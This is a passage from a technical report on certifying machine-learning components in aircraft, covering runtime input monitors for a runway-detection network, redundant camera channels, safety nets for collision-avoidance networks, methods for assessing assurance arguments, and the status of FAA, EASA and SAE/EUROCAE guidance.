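Innocuity is hardest to support when the network gives a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has never seen, because nothing inside the component can recognize the mistake. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concluded that developers cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behavior. They can search for it before flight, but they also need to keep the errors they miss from harming the aircraft.

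### Searching before flight

Späth and Daw proposed a search method in *Towards Detecting Unintended Behaviors in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* describes the method as analyzing unseen points within the foreseeable operating conditions to look for potential unintended behavior. These points are the hard case because they are valid inputs that were missing from the data. The GE team cites the method as related work but did not apply it to the runway network.

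Any such search needs a way to choose points and recognize bad outputs, and a simulator helps with both. Engineers can place the airplane between two positions that appear in the training data, generate the image and compare the network's estimate with the true position. But just six conditions with ten settings each give a million combinations, and testing them all can still miss a harmful region that lies between the settings.

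Without a simulator, engineers may have no correct answer to compare with, but they can still look for implausible jumps. If the network is right at 2 meters and at 3 meters from the centerline but outputs 9 meters for an image taken between them, the 9-meter output is wrong. This check misses errors that change gradually, such as an estimate that drifts further off as the light fades.

Engineers could also check the network for neuron outputs unlike those seen in training. The talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* warned that new inputs may cause these novel activations, which can lead to dangerous results. But novelty alone doesn't reliably indicate danger. Even a small network has far more conceivable patterns of zero and nonzero neurons than training images, so a harmless new image may well produce a new pattern.

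When a search finds a harmful output, the safety assessment has a new failure condition to address. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the 3/n bound on the failure rate applies to random samples from the operating conditions, not to a search that concentrates on gaps in the data.

### How well input filters work

An input filter has to measure how unfamiliar an input is. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the filter rejects any input whose reconstruction error is too large.

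In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe a system with this kind of filter. It identifies equipment plugged into an aircraft's computers, such as LED lights, from the voltages measured at different currents. LEDs have a characteristic voltage-current curve, so it is fairly clear what counts as "unfamiliar". The filter matters because mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire, a failure the team classifies as catastrophic.

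Camera images are much harder to filter. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well three monitors protect a network that finds runways during approach. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area they covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

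The monitors work in different ways:

- The **operating-condition monitor** uses other sensors to check whether the airplane's position and attitude are within the limits for a normal approach.
- The **image monitor** calculates an image's brightness, color saturation, disorder and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The **internal monitor** records the values in the network's last layer before the output for correct detections in training, and encloses them in boxes. It rejects a new detection whose values fall outside the boxes.

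The operating-condition and image monitors act before the network runs, as the GE input filter does, and the internal monitor acts afterward. In the table, the first three numeric columns are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
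| Operating-condition | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating-condition and internal | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues present this as a sign that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also reject 40.8% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accept. Adding the image monitor to the other two increases rejections by almost half without making the accepted answers any more reliable.

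Some of these rejections are deliberate, because the test set includes images from outside the permitted approach, which the operating-condition monitor should reject even if the network is right. The network was small, and the team chose simple monitors to illustrate the concepts, so the results do not set a limit on what filters can achieve. They do show why an applicant should report the error rate among accepted images as well as the number of errors caught.

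In a second experiment, the team damaged the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. The image monitor worked very well against some of these. It rejected every image with moderate defocus blur, which made the network wrong on 42.1% of images. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, almost twice as many as without blur, but the monitor rejected only 19.4%, about the same share as for undamaged images. This blur evidently affected the network much more than it changed the four properties the monitor measures.

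The internal monitor missed most of the errors caused by damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught about one error in 17. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the internal monitor on the rest.

In heavy fog, the network was right on 70.7% of the images, but the image monitor rejected about 94% of those correct answers. The team considers a high rejection rate acceptable for rare conditions. In the GE design, however, all three cameras would be in the same fog, and losing all three channels during landing is itself a catastrophic failure condition. Dario and colleagues conclude that, with their monitors, availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

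### Why "off-nominal" is hard to define for images

Engineers can identify an off-nominal temperature reading by comparing it with the highest and lowest training values. But a new runway image nearly always differs from every training image, so the filter has to distinguish differences that matter, such as a missing centerline, from those that don't, such as a different patch of grass.

The boundary could follow the specified operating conditions, the training data or the network's actual ability, which do not coincide. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public data set they used for training were within their operating conditions' limits for position and attitude, and they removed the rest. Their conditions also require clear daylight, but the data set does not record the weather, so the operating-condition monitor could not check it.

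A network may correctly handle some images outside its training distribution and fail on others well inside it. A filter that rejects all unfamiliar images therefore discards good answers and still passes the ordinary but unseen images that make Innocuity difficult. Ideally, the filter would accept exactly the images the network gets right, but identifying them requires the correct answer for every image, which nobody has.

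Pre-processing complicates the choice further. The GE filter receives images after the upstream component has removed their color and shifted their average brightness to 0.5. Two of the image monitor's four checks, saturation and average brightness, would then have nothing to measure. Engineers could move those checks to the camera unit, but the checks would lie outside the network component and need a separate requirement. The GE team also leaves open how engineers could reliably detect network failures in flight.

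### Three channels can make the same mistake

Because no filter can catch every error, the runway system compares the outputs of three networks, each with its own camera. Its only requirement for containing a wrong answer is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The rule misses the case where two channels are wrong in the same way. Suppose the airplane is on the centerline, but two channels place it 5 meters to the left. The third channel is right, but the system announces nothing because two of the three agree. A majority vote would choose the wrong position and steer the airplane 5 meters to the right.

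How often this happens depends on whether the channels' errors are independent. As an illustration, let each channel be dangerously wrong on one landing in a thousand, so p = 10⁻³. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two channels are wrong on the same landing is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

Even this overstates the danger, because two unrelated errors would often differ enough for the system to detect them. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that produces the same error in all three channels, the probability of a shared error is 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, about 33 times higher.

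Better networks help less when errors are shared. Reducing each channel's error rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ would make independent double errors a hundred times rarer, but shared errors only ten times rarer if they remained a tenth of the total. The probability of a catastrophic condition on a four-hour flight is limited to about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. With p = 10⁻³, the system could meet this limit only if at most four in a million of a channel's errors were shared. The GE team has no measurements of shared errors because it studied a network for only one camera.

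A bright seam in the pavement could look like the centerline in all three cameras' images, and processing that keeps the brightest pixels would preserve it in each one. Networks trained on pictures from the same simulated airport could also have the same gaps in their training. Different camera positions protect against a dirty lens, but much less against these shared causes of error.

The requirement also needs to specify the length of a cycle and how far apart two values must be to "disagree", but the GE team gives neither. Without a tolerance, estimates of 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 meters all disagree, and the system would announce a failure on almost every landing. If the tolerance is too wide, dangerous differences count as agreement.

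The cycle time determines how far the airplane can travel before the announcement. At one image per second, the rate used to record the training data, ten cycles take 10 seconds. An airplane rolling at 50 meters per second would cover 500 meters in that time, and an uncorrected heading error of 4 degrees would take it about 35 meters sideways. At 20 cycles per second, it would move less than 2 meters sideways before the announcement. At either rate, a single cycle in which two channels happened to agree would restart the count.

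The rule also does not define what should happen if one filter blocks its image and the two remaining values differ. An announcement would not be enough in one of the GE scenarios, where no human can take over and the system would need another way to keep the airplane on the runway. The team describes its use of redundancy as "a simple notional example", and an applicant would have to develop it much further to satisfy C2, the premise that requirements mitigate every identified failure condition.

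One remedy is to use dissimilar channels, so that a single cause is less likely to produce errors in all of them. In their safety assessment of emergency lighting, Luettig and colleagues call for dissimilar, redundant parts to prevent shared errors from disabling the whole system. For the runway system, engineers could check the cameras against satellite positioning or a radio beam that marks the centerline. These sources have their own faults, but painted lines and pavement seams do not affect them.

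Aircraft designers have long used such arrangements, and Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examined how including machine learning in familiar aviation architectures affects the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a more general reason for building protection around a network. They argue that critical components require near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for machine learning, so they would design the system to trust it as little as possible.

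In run-time assurance, a monitor checks whether the system is staying within safe limits and switches to a more trustworthy backup if it isn't. The backup could be a simple controller or, in some cases, a stored list of correct answers. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* included results from a flight demonstration of run-time assurance techniques.

### Safety nets

A safety net replaces a network's output wherever engineers know it to be wrong. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for simplified versions of two collision-avoidance systems. One advises the pilot to turn, and the other advises the pilot to climb or descend. Both systems already have tables of correct advisories, and the networks only compress them.

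The team built and used each safety net in four steps:

1. Take every point on a grid of possible encounters, with its correct advisory from the original table.
2. Train networks to reproduce those advisories.
3. Run the networks on every grid point and store a correction for each one they get wrong.
4. In flight, round the current encounter to the nearest grid point. Use the stored correction if there is one, and the network's advisory otherwise.

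The team used all the data for both training and checking. This would normally make the test too easy, but these networks only have to handle the grid points in the data, and the check covers every one. An inaccurate network is also acceptable because it only makes the list of corrections longer.

| | Turning system | Climb and descent system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
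| Average share correct without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems give the advisory from the original table at every grid point. This is strong evidence for Correctness if the requirement is to reproduce the table on the grid. It also helps with Innocuity, because the safety net replaces a wrong advisory at any of these points whatever the cause, so assessors do not have to foresee why a network might give one.

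The evidence on memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with the 4 GiB that a table-based version of the full collision-avoidance system would need, but their own grids are far smaller. A plain list with one byte per grid point would give the same advisories and take about 2 MiB for the turning system and 35 MiB for the other. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding safety nets. The list would not need to store coordinates, because the software could calculate each encounter's place in it.

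The team estimates that more compact storage could reduce the second system's safety net from about 223 MiB to 20 MiB by using 17 bytes per correction instead of about 280. At 17 bytes, the corrections take less space than a list with one byte per point only if the networks are wrong on fewer than about 6% of the points. At 280 bytes, the limit is about 0.4%. The networks also take up space, so the error rate must be somewhat lower than these limits for the whole system to be smaller than the list.

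A full-size system would benefit more from compression but might still not fit. The team estimates that each of the turning system's 40 parts would have about 1.2 billion grid points, so a list with one byte per point would take about 48 GB. If the networks were still wrong on 0.35% of the points and each correction took 13 bytes, the corrections would need about 2.2 GB, while a recent flight management computer from GE has 512 MB of memory. The error rate could also change, because the full system has to represent more complicated behavior.

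Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. On a desktop processor, the safety nets averaged 20 and 46 millionths of a second per advisory, while the collision-avoidance system needs about one advisory per second. An aircraft processor would be slower, but the margin is large.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. The turning system's grid has values for 40 and 60 seconds until closest approach but none between them, so the software treats an encounter 49 seconds away as if it were 40 seconds away. Directions on the grid are 9 degrees apart. The original table-based systems interpolate between grid points instead of choosing the nearest one, so the safety net does not reproduce their behavior between grid points. An applicant would need separate evidence that rounding cannot lead to a dangerous advisory.

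Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, that covered the spaces between grid points. Its developers divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advisories agreed with the table throughout each box. They stored the table's answers for the boxes where they could not confirm agreement. This gives a stronger guarantee, but the study covered only encounters with zero seconds until closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

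The runway network cannot have a safety net of this kind because no table contains the correct position for every possible image. Engineers could store corrections for the test images the network gets wrong, but a camera would almost never produce exactly those images again. To cover similar images, they would have to decide which differences leave the correct answer unchanged, and would face the same problem as the designers of input filters.

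## Judging whether the argument holds

Proofs, test results and monitors support a property argument only if the argument uses them properly, which someone has to check. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives a procedure for this check. It is adapted from the general method in *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021), published three months earlier. The example is a hypothetical drone subsystem that uses machine learning to choose collision-avoidance maneuvers.

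### The questions an assessor asks

The assessor divides the argument into steps, each with one claim, and asks four questions about each step:

1. Is the form right?
2. Are the premises believable and relevant?
3. Is the reasoning relevant and consistent with current knowledge?
4. Does the step give enough confidence to accept the claim?

The question about form is mostly clerical, but it can catch serious mistakes. In one exercise, the assessor rejects an argument for Intent because its definitions come from an unpublished 2017 presentation instead of the current text. The same check would catch an argument about a neural network if the test results cited in it were for an older set of weights.

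A premise is believable if everyone accepts it, if specialists in the field accept it, or if another step or an accepted document supports it. Stakeholders may also agree to treat it as an assumption if the applicant labels it as one. While the applicant is still writing the argument, the assessor can accept a premise whose support will come later, but no such premise may remain at the final assessment.

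Premises can be true and still fail to support the claim. In another exercise, the applicant tested the drone subsystem in a simulator developed for a different aircraft and got correct results. The assessor should reject this step because the applicant must demonstrate Correctness in the real system or in an environment that represents it.

Faulty reasoning can be harder to spot. Holloway and Wasson give the example of concluding that Joe is an excellent baseball player because he plays on an excellent team. An applicant would make the same mistake by concluding that a network is right on 99% of night images because it is right on 99% of all images. The notation helps because the applicant has to write the reasoning down, and nobody would knowingly write "what is true of the whole is true of each part".

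To find what the applicant left out, the assessor looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim. Suppose Jeremiah is told to pick a whole number from 1 to 20, and the claim is that he picked one below 12. Eleven of the 20 numbers are below 12, so the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Holloway and Wasson say this would be enough for an American civil court, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not, but not for a criminal conviction. The 55% depends on the unstated premise that Jeremiah is equally likely to pick any number, and someone who knows that he favors 13 should be less confident. A failure rate calculated from test images also depends on an unstated premise, that the aircraft will meet the conditions shown in those images in the same proportions.

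Wasson and Holloway also tell assessors not to require arguments about the two stated assumptions, which concern the stakeholders' knowledge and the conduct of the safety assessment. But premise C1 of the GE argument is that the safety assessment identified every failure condition, and an assessor who considered C1 exempt would skip the premise on which Innocuity depends most. It seems more sensible to exempt the assessment process but still examine any premise about its results.

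### How one flaw spreads

After judging each step separately, the assessor combines the results. Wasson and Holloway's longest exercise has eight steps. The conclusion of the top step is that the drone subsystem has all three properties, and the other steps support it. In one of those steps, the conclusion is that the subsystem does what its requirements call for, and the evidence is three acceptable documents. Wasson and Holloway stipulate that the reasoning in this step violates the constraint on tiers, the intermediate layers between requirements and product, so the assessor rejects the step.

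The argument for Correctness uses the rejected claim as a premise, so it fails too. The top step depends on Correctness, so the whole argument fails, even though the assessor found nothing wrong with the steps for Intent. This failure identifies the step the applicant needs to repair, but does not show that the subsystem is unsafe. After the repair, the assessor must recheck everything that depends on that step.

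The exercise stipulates that the reasoning violates the constraint, so it skips the harder task of recognizing a violation. Wasson and Holloway decline to explain how an assessor would do this in practice, because they have no real cases to learn from. They also consider this constraint the part of the text most in need of change or removal. An assessor of a neural network would need guidance on recognizing violations to judge the long step from written requirements to trained weights.

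The argument for Innocuity in the same exercise has one premise, that the requirements call for every part of the subsystem. The assessor accepts it provisionally because support could come later. With a trained network, that support would probably never come, since nobody can trace individual weights to requirements. Another version requires the applicant to identify the surplus parts and their effects, which presents the same problem. Wasson and Holloway acknowledge that researchers have "few leads" for showing that a learned system has no unintended behavior.

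### Raising and answering a defeater

Another claim in the drone exercise is that the requirements account for all foreseeable operating conditions. The only premise for this claim is that they account for everything on a list written for the subsystem's predecessor. An assessor could raise the defeater that the new drone may meet conditions the old one did not.

Suppose the predecessor only inspected pipelines, while the new drone also monitors fires. Smoke could hide other aircraft from its sensors, but the old list does not include smoke. The premise may then be true, because the requirements cover every condition on the list, even though the claim is false.

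The applicant could remove the doubt about smoke by writing a new list for the new missions, adding requirements for smoke, and testing the subsystem against them. The applicant could instead prohibit flights near fires, but the argument would then need a premise that operators will obey the limit.

The assessor could then object that the new list may also be incomplete. Reviews by pilots and records of earlier flights would reduce this doubt but could not eliminate it. The defeater would stay open, so the assessor would have to decide whether the remaining doubt was small enough for the assurance level.

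Holloway and Wasson's rule for this decision does not work as written. They say an argument fails if the believability of a defeater exceeds the required level of confidence. Suppose an assessor needs 99% confidence in a claim, and a defeater that would make the claim false has a 10% chance of being true. Confidence in the claim can then be at most 90%, but the argument would still pass because 10% does not exceed 99%. Under this rule, a stricter confidence requirement would also make defeaters easier to ignore. The assessor should instead ask whether the claim still has enough support once the defeater is taken into account.

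Finding good defeaters takes imagination, and an applicant may overlook the ones that would be hardest to answer. Software could suggest more. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes practical experience using AI to generate defeaters for assurance cases. People would still have to judge which suggestions mattered, and a long list would not show that none were missing.

### An argument with its doubts left open

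Luettig and colleagues applied the properties to ADIMA, which identifies equipment plugged into an aircraft's computers. They considered it for cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. One network classifies LEDs by color, and an input filter flags aged LEDs and devices that are not LEDs.

The team measured 20 LEDs in each of four colors, 20 times per LED, which gave 1,600 voltage-current curves for training and validation. It collected separate data on aged LEDs, motors and empty connections.

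| Part tested | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | New LEDs, training and validation data | All correct |
| Classifier | Aged LEDs | 83.3% correct |
| Classifier | Motors and empty connections | All wrong, mostly with 100% confidence |
| Filter | New LEDs | 14% flagged as aged |
| Filter | Aged LEDs | 16.5% accepted as new |
| Filter | Motors and other clearly unfamiliar inputs | Handled correctly |

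The classifier can only answer with one of the four colors, so it was bound to be wrong about motors. The system therefore relies on the filter to guard against fire. The filter's typical reconstruction error for an unknown device is more than a thousand times that for an intact LED, but the error for an aged LED is less than twice that for an intact one, which explains why the filter confuses new and aged LEDs.

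An assessor could question this evidence. The team picked the training and validation curves at random, so curves from the same LED probably appear in both sets, and the perfect score is weak evidence of how the network would perform on new LEDs. The motor data came from only 20 motors. Even if those were a random sample of the motors someone might plug in, 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

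The results also appear to conflict with the requirement that ADIMA predict the health of LEDs with less than 1% false negatives and, apparently, at most 5% false positives. If "aged" counts as unhealthy, the filter's error rates of 16.5% and 14% are well above these limits. The team accepts the errors because an aged LED still works and a new one flagged as aged may have a shorter life. That may be reasonable, but the requirement should then explicitly allow such errors.

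The team wrote a property argument for the level A version and marked the necessary premises that its development work had not addressed. It calls these defeaters. They include doubts about whether:

- the list of operating conditions is complete and the data represent them;
- the team considered enough characteristics of the network when validating its design;
- the filter would recognize every kind of unsuitable device;
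- the amount of test data is sufficient, since no accepted measure exists;
- the argument for Innocuity covers every source of unintended behavior.

Testing confirmed one of these doubts. The temperature measurements turned out to include a different type of green LED, whose curve resembled that of an ordinary blue one, so the classifier labeled it blue and the filter accepted it. The team had investigated factors such as temperature and cable length, but its data did not cover variation between LED types. According to the safety assessment, mistaking one color for another has no safety effect, but the same kind of oversight would be catastrophic if a heater or motor had the curve of an LED.

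Temperature remains a source of doubt. The team planned to test one LED of each color at up to 65 °C but took no measurements below 20 °C, and an aircraft parked overnight in winter gets much colder than that. Some yellow LEDs were misclassified at high temperatures, which the team says needs further inspection.

Luettig and colleagues conclude that the properties helped them find gaps in machine-learning technology, especially in verification. They value the freedom to propose evidence suited to a specific system, but note that the authority must first approve the proposal, which can complicate certification. They also say their argument demonstrates that ADIMA has the properties, which the open defeaters contradict at level A. Still, the argument makes the gaps visible, as an assessor would want.

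### Comparing arguments for different systems

In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth and colleagues used the properties to define and assess a means of compliance for each of three publicly available machine-learning applications in aviation. They see argument-based certification as a promising way to approve technologies that lack established practices, particularly when applicants cannot test them in flight before certification.

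In its view, authorities could compare different applicants' arguments for similar technologies, identify the best practices and assess the risks of new ones. For example, if four applicants each defended a runway network against the same defeater and only one had tested in fog, the authority could ask the others why they had not. But because the three systems needed different strategies, a method accepted for one would not automatically suit another.

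Neither study tests how independent assessors would judge the arguments. Zamira Daw, who co-wrote the ADIMA study, also belongs to the working group behind the properties. But the ADIMA team published its requirements, code, data and arguments, so others could assess the same material and compare their verdicts.

### Bias, disagreement and confidence

Critics can object that property arguments invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Applicants start from the claim that their product deserves approval and search for premises to support it. Wasson and Holloway describe writing an argument as "constructing toward approval". Defeaters help only if someone has a reason to look for damaging ones. In the ADIMA project, different people collected the training and test data, but the person who collected the test data also did the analysis and implementation.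 An independent assessor would be better placed to question the results.

The step-by-step procedure could also hide problems. While judging one step, the assessor must assume that the steps supporting it are sound, despite any doubts about them. This keeps a large argument manageable but makes it easier to miss a flaw in how the steps fit together, such as two steps that assume different operating conditions. The final stage checks whether every step passed and whether every chain ends in accepted premises. It does not check whether small doubts in many steps add up to a large one.

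If each of the eleven premises in the 2023 GE argument had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. An assessor might therefore find each premise convincing and still have little reason to trust the whole argument.

This calculation shows how doubt can accumulate, but it can't measure confidence in a real argument. Premises are rarely independent, and nobody knows how to decide whether "the requirements capture every need" is 95% or 80% likely. Holloway and Wasson reject such calculations, writing that probability is not a mathematical theory of confidence and that no such theory exists yet.

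Engineers can still measure confidence in some of the evidence. Luettig and colleagues report that the rules for landing in low visibility allow an applicant to demonstrate performance at a 90% confidence level with at least 46 successful approaches. If the true success rate were 95%, 46 successes in a row would occur about 9% of the time. Every assessor can apply that threshold in the same way, but it doesn't measure how confident they should be that the 46 approaches covered the right conditions.

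Level A should require more confidence than level D, but Wasson and Holloway say that only case studies can clarify how this would work in practice. Their exercises assume that an authority has already set the required levels of confidence. Without agreed levels, two assessors could share the same doubts about a network and reach opposite decisions.

Assessors may also disagree about the doubts themselves. Holloway and Wasson expect consistent answers about an argument's form, and they give objective criteria for whether a premise is believable. But they concede that no general objective criteria exist for judging relevance, and that the final decision requires "argumentation judgment", for which they offer no concrete guidelines. They do not claim that anyone has used their method on an actual project.

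Even the model answer to the eight-step exercise names the wrong step in two of its verdicts. One of these records the argument for Innocuity as acceptable without conditions, although the earlier, correct verdict made this depend on a premise that still needed support. Someone who read only the later verdict could think that Innocuity was settled. The slip is harmless in an exercise, but a real argument is much larger. Wasson and Holloway estimate that people can follow tens of steps, or perhaps a few hundred, before they lose track of the reasoning.

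Some supporters of the approach also criticize how people use it. Holloway helped write *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* in 2006. He and Wasson complain of "arguments" that are really flowcharts, or checklists that connect one claim to a long row of evidence without any reasoning. They want applicants and authorities to start with small pilot projects and to train people before buying dedicated software. They also cite *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli and colleagues, 2021) on the need for empirical research. The most useful experiment for certification would be to give several trained assessors the same argument with planted flaws, then count how many flaws each found and how often their verdicts agreed.

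### What established standards have in their favor

Supporters can reply with Holloway's point that nobody has proved the established standards sufficient either. Assessors who apply DO-178C also use judgment, for example when they decide whether a review was thorough enough. Much of the argument stays implicit under DO-178C, and writing it down may reveal doubts that were already there.

One of Holloway and Wasson's exercises presents the argument that software is suitable for an aircraft because it complies with DO-178C and because the aircraft's safety assessment satisfies the regulations. Even this familiar argument has problems, according to the answer, and no assessor can accept it without knowing how much confidence is required.

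The reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects property arguments merely because they depend on judgment. It is less helpful for neural networks, which have no comparable service record. Wasson and Holloway describe the properties as a generalization of established practice, but the record of that practice gives less support to an argument for a network. Such an argument keeps only the practice's goals and replaces much of its evidence, including tracing and structural coverage.

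Service experience also corrects mistaken reasoning. Holloway and Wasson explain that an accident investigation may reveal a condition or interaction that everyone had dismissed as too unlikely, and assessors then stop accepting arguments that omit it. Conventional aircraft software has benefited from many such corrections. Assessors have much less knowledge to draw on when they judge whether the reasoning about a network is "consistent with current knowledge".

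Luettig and colleagues describe a "chicken and egg" dilemma in which an aircraft needs certification before it flies, but engineers establish good practices partly through flying. They suggest using complex applications with low criticality as a testing ground. Experience with a network that controls cabin lights could show which defeaters assessors had underestimated, at little risk to anyone. It would provide much weaker evidence about a level A runway network, because that network has different inputs and ways to fail.

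## Where regulators stand and how process-based routes compare

The overarching properties can have a service record only if regulators accept them for real products. According to *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the FAA and NASA were still considering them in July 2026 as a basis for an alternative means of compliance. No later source reports that the FAA or EASA has accepted them.

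No published source confirms that a regulator has approved any product through the overarching properties, with or without a neural network. Publications from the earlier trials present arguments and case studies but report no approvals. An unpublicized approval could exist, but other applicants could not learn from it.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

In a briefing on machine learning, the FAA (2023) listed the overarching properties as a research topic. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize the seven principles of the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which do not mention the properties. One principle is that applicants should use existing safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate. This could allow applicants to use the properties, because tracing and structural coverage are inadequate for neural networks. But the FAA also wants to rely on industry consensus standards,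 and the properties are not such a standard.

The FAA will also begin with frozen models, which suits the runway network, and with low-criticality functions, which rules out starting at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements, but nobody can trace individual weights to requirements.

The FAA handles new methods through issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree on a means of compliance for a particular case. An applicant who wanted to use the overarching properties would probably have to propose them this way.

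Collins Aerospace has obtained an approved issue paper for a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The small network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out, without much risk, what evidence a network needs. It submitted descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with the results of testing against the requirements.

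The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Darren Cofer, who co-wrote this account, works for Collins. The account records an agreed means of compliance but mentions neither an approved product containing the network nor any use of the overarching properties.

The FAA has also told industry which characteristics of a trained network it wants applicants to write requirements for. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six of these characteristics, and the last column of the table applies them to the runway network.

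| Characteristic | Meaning | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the answers in the data | Separate errors in position and heading |
| Behavior | Outputs inside and outside the operating domain | Estimates in specified weather, and the response to snow if the domain excludes it |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of error in use | Likely error on new landings |
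| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | How far the tests support the claimed accuracy |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Shift in position when an image is slightly disturbed |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images from every specified lighting condition and runway type |

The applicant then has to show that the deployed system meets these requirements. This is close to Correctness, since the evidence concerns the finished product. It matches Innocuity less well, because the FAA defines unintended behavior as the network's output *outside* its operating domain. A wrong answer to an ordinary runway image therefore counts as intended behavior with an error. The applicant would have to limit such errors statistically, whereas the GE team treats any that could contribute to a hazard as a failure condition that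 needs mitigation.

### The draft industry standard

SAE International, which publishes ARP4754A, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, are jointly writing a process standard for machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. If regulators recognized it, applicants on both sides of the Atlantic could follow one set of objectives, as they do with DO-178C.

The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported that the first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and gave June 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now describes it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later, so the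 first applicants may have to work without them.

The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, at levels C and D. Applicants must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The committee presents this limit as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for the higher levels.

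The level A runway system is therefore outside the standard. A manufacturer that used the same network in a level C function would first define a machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. For the runway network, this would include cropping the picture and reducing it to 128 pixels. The GE argument excludes those steps, which an upstream component performs, so the draft standard's boundary is wider and includes one of the riskier interfaces.

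The manufacturer would then:

1. write requirements for the constituent, such as the largest permitted errors in position and heading;
2. set quality criteria for the images and divide them into training, validation and test sets;
3. build, train and optimize the network;
4. check that the requirements are complete and that the data, processing and trained network meet them;
5. implement the network under DO-178C or DO-254, then check in the integrated system that it has kept the performance of the trained version.

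The last check has to take place in the integrated system because tests of a single software or hardware item cannot show that the implementation is faithful to the trained network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. The existing standards for those items stay the same.

The FAA has reservations about this draft because it concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed network. SAE International and EUROCAE maintain that their approach is based on performance, and that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This approach depends on choosing suitable thresholds. For example, the runway network could meet a limit on its average score and still make much larger errors at night. The process can require the manufacturer to set thresholds, but someone still has to establish how they relate to the risk of the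 airplane leaving the runway.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA began with general guidance rather than individual applications. Its central idea is learning assurance, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained network must meet its requirements and perform well on new and disturbed inputs.

EASA and Daedalean's process is W-shaped. It adds a second descent and ascent for the network to the conventional V, in which engineers work down from requirements to implementation and back up through tests. According to Cima and colleagues, developers prepare the data, choose the metrics and candidate designs, train the network and evaluate it on a test set. They then implement the network on the target platform and verify it again.

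Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of EASA's objectives, which would expose most of the gaps in the public runway network:

- **Data quality.** The applicant must define and verify requirements on completeness, accuracy and labeling. Images from one simulated runway would be incomplete for any wider operating domain.
- **Performance.** The applicant must choose suitable metrics and check them on independent data. A score that adds squared meters to squared degrees would be hard to defend.
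- **Generalization.** The applicant must quantify how well the network will perform on new inputs. Theoretical bounds are too loose to help much here, so an independent test set would have to provide most of the evidence.
- **Implementation.** The applicant must document each transformation between training and flight, and show that it does not degrade the network's behavior.

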